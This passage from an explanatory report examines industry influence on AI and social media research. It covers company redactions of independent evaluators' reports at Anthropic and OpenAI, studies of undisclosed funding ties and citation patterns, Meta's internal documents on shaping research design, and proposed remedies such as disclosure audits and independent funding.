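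Both companies have since offered better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would have employee-like access and would publish their results. The company said evaluators should not hold its shares. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees are taking part and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. However, the company can still require redactions.

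OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, with limited access and the right to explain the limits publicly. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

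A company's right to redact research can matter a great deal even if the company cannot veto publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR took no payment for the work, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and tell readers how much they depended on the redacted evidence. Google's reviewers had given readers of the recommendation paper no such warning.

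A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the missing material is commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White refused to give the committee the full report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

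## Whether research with industry ties differs from other research

The counts and incidents described so far do not show whether scholars with company ties write different things from scholars without them. The percentages below come from the closest large comparison, which covers only research on social media, not AI ethics. Both fields study recommendation algorithms and some of the same companies.

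### Social media research in leading journals

Joseph Bak-Coleman, Jevin West, Cailin O'Connor and Carl Bergstrom collected 295 articles from Science, Nature, PNAS and their sister journals for *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They searched public records for ties between the articles' authors and Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which all own social media platforms. A tie meant funding, employment or joint work with a company's staff in the previous three to five years, depending on each journal's disclosure rules.

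A reader could identify an industry tie from the paper itself in 20% of cases, but the search found ties in 49%. The difference is the "nearly one-third" of studies with undisclosed ties that Science reported, as quoted in UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Of the 227 papers with a declaration of no competing interests, 42% had ties.

Joint work was the most common tie, and a researcher writing about Facebook may not think of a former co-author at Microsoft as a competing interest. A paper also counted if any one of its authors had a tie, so half the papers had ties even though only 21% of the 1,210 authors did. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. They tended to be prominent, and authors with six or more papers in the collection almost always had a tie.

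The search also missed many industry ties. When the researchers checked the CVs of journal editors, public records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. The true share of papers with ties is therefore probably above 49%.

Editors and reviewers decide which papers a journal accepts, so their ties matter too. Of the 80 academics who had edited papers in the collection, 34% had ties, and none of the published papers mentioned these ties. The figure for authors was 21%, but the researchers read editors' CVs and not authors', so the more thorough search may explain some of the gap. Editors with ties had also handled a few papers by their own recent co-authors, which journals normally forbid. The researchers found no editor without ties who had done this.

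Most reviewers are anonymous. Of the 82 whom the journals named, about 30% had ties recent enough to declare, though they may have told the editors privately. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used that rate to estimate how many papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. They already knew that 194 papers had an author or editor with one, which left 101. If each of those had two reviewers, and each reviewer had a 30% chance of a tie, about half of the 101 would have a reviewer with a tie. That would make the total roughly 83% of all papers. The estimate from the researchers' own statistical model is 79.9%.

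They conclude that at most one paper in five is likely to be free of industry influence. The figure doesn't show influence, because a reviewer who once co-wrote a paper with a Google employee has a tie but may not have influenced anything. It also depends on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named and may not be typical.

Comparing the papers' topics is more informative about whether the research differs. The researchers sorted the papers into five groups by the earlier work each paper cited. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers in each group would have them. That was roughly true for mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. But ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and uncommon in research on platform dynamics, which includes how the structure of a network affects what spreads. The misinformation group had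 nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, but its papers received about half as many citations each.

This pattern would suit the companies, since research on users' mistakes draws attention away from the product's design. But it may have other causes, such as demands from governments and the public that platforms act on misinformation, which gave companies reason to fund work on it regardless of the findings. Mental health is also at least as risky a subject for Meta as platform design, yet ties were no rarer in research on it. The study compared research topics and did not test whether researchers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies.

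Other researchers cannot easily check the results, because the team withheld its data and code to avoid identifying individuals. The team did declare its own links to industry. For example, Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at conferences that two of its four members attended, and Microsoft had funded the centre where those two work.

### Funding and citations at AI conferences

Gnewuch and colleagues studied AI research directly, but didn't separate out ethics research. They sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders named in the acknowledgements. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The researchers suggest that companies were publishing more of their work on their own websites and on servers that don't require peer review, so the fall may not mean that companies had lost interest.

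Their headline result is that 12% of industry-funded papers achieved high citation rates, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages come from the h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from a five-year period have at least *h* citations each. The researchers divided each group's index by its number of papers:

| Funding | Papers | h5-index | Index divided by papers | Median citations |
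|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 |

Dividing the index by the number of papers favours small groups. If ten papers have 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 citation, six have at least five citations but only five have at least six, so the index is 5, or 50% of the papers. Adding ten more papers with the same citations raises the index only to 7, or 35% of the 20 papers, even though the typical paper is no different. The threshold for counting a paper also differed, at 893 citations in the publicly funded group and 570 in the industry group.

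The medians are a fairer comparison, and industry-funded papers still have the most citations. A typical one had about twice as many as a paper with public or non-profit funding, and more than eight times as many as an unfunded paper. But funding explains little of the difference between individual papers. The researchers report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and take this to mean that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. That share is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

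They also measured insularity, meaning how much each group cites its own work. They took the share of citations in industry-funded papers that went to other industry-funded papers, and subtracted the average share across all three groups. The difference was 2 percentage points, which indicates a slight preference for citing work from the same group. This preference was stronger in the other two groups, which contradicts the study's title, where industry-funded papers are described as having "greater insularity".

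The third measure was recency, the average age of the work that a paper cites. The average was 4.79 years for industry-funded papers and 4.92 years for those with public or non-profit funding, a gap of about seven weeks. For unfunded papers it was just over five years. The mix of subjects could explain differences this small, since more than half of the industry-funded papers were in language processing or computer vision, and both fields were changing quickly at the time.

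None of these measures can detect bias. Researchers cite a paper when they use its software, build on its method or attack its conclusions, and all of these citations count equally. Meta's paper introducing PyTorch, a popular programming tool for machine learning, has many citations because people use the tool. A misleading paper on the harms of AI could have very few citations, or thousands from people who believed it.

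To measure bias, researchers have to compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers on the same question, as they have done in medicine. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, an earlier paper by Bak-Coleman's team, cites reviews showing that studies funded by drug and device makers report better results for the products than other studies do. Tobacco-funded scientists were also less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer.

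For technology companies, the same paper gives individual examples. In one, Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being and accepted results with up to a 10% chance of arising by luck (*p* < 0.1). A later study by Meta and academics tested whether leaving Facebook changed how people voted in the 2020 US election. It found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump, with *p* = 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the *p*-value to 0.076, and the team reported no significant effect. Under the earlier study's threshold, the result would still have counted as an effect. But the correction is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, and social scientists became much stricter about statistics in the 14 years between the two papers. The comparison shows how a choice of method can help a company, but not that Meta chose its methods for that reason.

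### How funding can shift a field without changing anyone's mind

Industrial selection could make funded work differ from unfunded work even if every researcher is honest. For example, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, drug companies funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Many of those researchers then became leaders in the field, partly because of that funding.

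Company funding can change the balance of a field's findings without changing any researcher's views. In a hypothetical field, 50 researchers use a method whose results always favour a company, and another 50 use a method whose results never do. Each writes one paper a year, so 50 of the field's 100 papers favour the company. The company then funds the first 50, who hire assistants and write two papers a year each. The field now produces 150 papers a year, of which 100, or 67%, favour the company.

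Pressure on individuals could produce the same percentage. Suppose instead that the funding doesn't increase anyone's output, but 17 of the second fifty start writing favourable papers because they fear losing their grants. Then 67 of the field's 100 papers favour the company. Someone who looked only at the published papers as a whole would see 67% in both cases.

Following researchers over time would help to distinguish selection from pressure, because under selection those who receive a grant publish more but reach the same kinds of conclusions as before, while under pressure their conclusions change. A list of everyone who applied for the company's money, including those it rejected, would show whether it preferred applicants whose earlier work suited it. Even these records could mislead, because a researcher who drops a topic the company would dislike in order to apply has responded to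 pressure but looks like someone the company selected. Early drafts and abandoned proposals might reveal the change of topic.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues had none of this information, and they write that they cannot tell whether company ties changed scientists' priorities or companies chose scientists who already shared the companies' priorities. These two explanations call for different remedies, because protecting scholars from retaliation would help them resist pressure but would not change which scholars companies choose.

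### Meta's internal documents

Companies hold many of the records that could settle the question but rarely publish them. In October 2026, a lawsuit accusing Meta of harming minors made some of the company's internal correspondence public. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta had resisted its own staff's efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

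One of those efforts involved a study of young people that Meta researchers were running with the University of Chicago. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, quotes the researchers complaining that the company's lawyers were trying to "block or redesign" it. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a version that covered only social support and positive outcomes. They also understood that the lawyers would not approve any study that followed people over a long period. A study with those limits would be unlikely to find lasting harm, even if the academics working on it were honest.

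O'Connor, one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, calls this design bias. The company restricts the question before anyone has a result, which distinguishes design bias from selection and from pressure on a scholar's conclusions. In other documents, described in O'Connor's *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026), Meta's staff discussed proposing a review of youth mental health to the US National Academies of Sciences in order to shape its questions. As a fallback, they considered working with another group and making sure it did not evaluate product features.

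Some of the documents record only ideas. In minutes from March 2023, Meta staff discussed how to get academics to disavow Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to teenagers' poor mental health. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026) quotes the Guardian as saying it is unclear whether Meta acted on these ideas. The published extracts also don't show how Meta chose which academics to fund, so they are better evidence of design bias than of industrial selection.

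Scholars who agree with Meta have since had to defend themselves. Candice Odgers, who has studied young people's mental health for 25 years, criticised the science in Haidt's book. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2026) wrote that Meta does not fund her research and had never approached her to shape what she says in public. Agreement with a company is weak evidence of its influence, because some independent researchers will reach conclusions it likes. Academics with industry funding also complained to O'Connor that their friends at Meta are good people and good researchers. That may well be true, but industrial selection can happen even when every researcher is honest.

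### What companies contribute

Industry ties have benefits. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites research from 2005 which found that academics with industry funding published more and could take on more novel and interesting topics. But higher output also drives industrial selection in the example above, so a grant can help a good scientist do more good work while tilting the field towards that scientist's methods.

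Companies also supply tools that universities cannot easily make. Aitken and colleagues examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model, a system already trained on large amounts of text. Nearly all such models came from companies. Training a fairly modest one cost well over $1.3 million, according to a 2020 estimate. Without the companies' models, many academics could not have done their research.

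In the same survey, 11 of the 50 papers by academics alone analysed how existing systems work, compared with 5 of the 44 papers with a company author. Code or data was released for 94% of the academic papers and 75% of those with a company author. Only three of the 100 papers were about ethics, two by academics alone and one with a company author, which is too few to compare.

Aitken and colleagues argue that, without evidence of intent or a way to know what researchers would otherwise have done, it is very hard to tell whether this reliance shows that companies control the field or reflects a collaboration that benefits both sides.

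Bak-Coleman's team doesn't want to separate universities from industry completely either. Working with companies gives academics data they could not otherwise see, and can turn their findings into better products. But academics often can't check that data. In Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, researchers waited almost two years for a dataset. They had written several papers before learning that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing from it. Nothing suggests that Facebook left them out on purpose, but nobody outside the company could have compared the dataset with the original.

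### Disclosure, audits and independent money

Mandatory disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the Abdallas proposed some form of it, as did Bosten and Kleinberg. But the leading journals in the social media study already required disclosure, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no clear sign that authors had become more likely to comply over time. Medicine has had stricter rules for longer and still has trouble enforcing them. Mesa's *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments* describes an analysis of 62 clinical trial reports published in 2017 by two top medical journals, which found that 81% of authors had failed to disclose payments from industry.

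Someone therefore needs to check that researchers follow disclosure rules. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* recommends that journals prompt authors, reviewers and editors several times about conflicts of interest, keep a shared database of those conflicts, and punish failures to disclose them, if necessary by retracting papers. Retraction seems harsh for most cases, since the paper blames lax habits more than deliberate concealment. Bak-Coleman made a milder proposal to Science, that journals audit all the social media research they have published and issue corrections where authors broke the rules. The Berkman Klein Center reported his proposal in *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). To catch most ties, the auditors would need full CVs or the companies' own lists of grants, because public records miss so many.

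Even perfect disclosure would not undo industrial selection. In the invented example, suppose all 100 favourable papers carry an accurate note about their funding. The published research is still 67% favourable. A reader who ignores every funded paper is left with 50 papers, all unfavourable, although the researchers are evenly divided. To recover the even split, the reader would have to count researchers instead of papers, and would need to know that the funding had doubled the funded researchers' output, which isn't included in a disclosure note.

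Disclosure also cannot reveal what a company keeps from its partners or its readers. The studies of the 2020 election named Meta as a collaborator, but it emerged only later that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms during the research. Readers also cannot learn from an author's disclosure about a study that a company's lawyers prevented.

Independent funding and access to data could deal with some of these problems. The European Union's Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for a legal right of access to platform data, which would make researchers less dependent on companies' goodwill. Matching the companies' money is harder. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, though most of that presumably had nothing to do with social effects. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* puts US federal grants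 for research on misinformation and disinformation at $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. In June 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reported new British public funding for university AI laboratories.

Researchers who refuse company money still face obstacles. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) surveyed the coalition's members, who do not take funding from Big Tech. Among the AI researchers, 72% named AI developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier. This figure may be higher than for researchers in general, since the members chose to join a group that campaigns on the issue.

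The coalition also complains that the US government has cut grants, and that the remaining donors, many with close links to Silicon Valley, prefer research on distant threats from AI to research on present harms. Whether or not that preference is right, any funder with strong preferences, including a government or charity, can skew a field by choosing which research to support. Several funders with different priorities would protect against this better than a single independent one.
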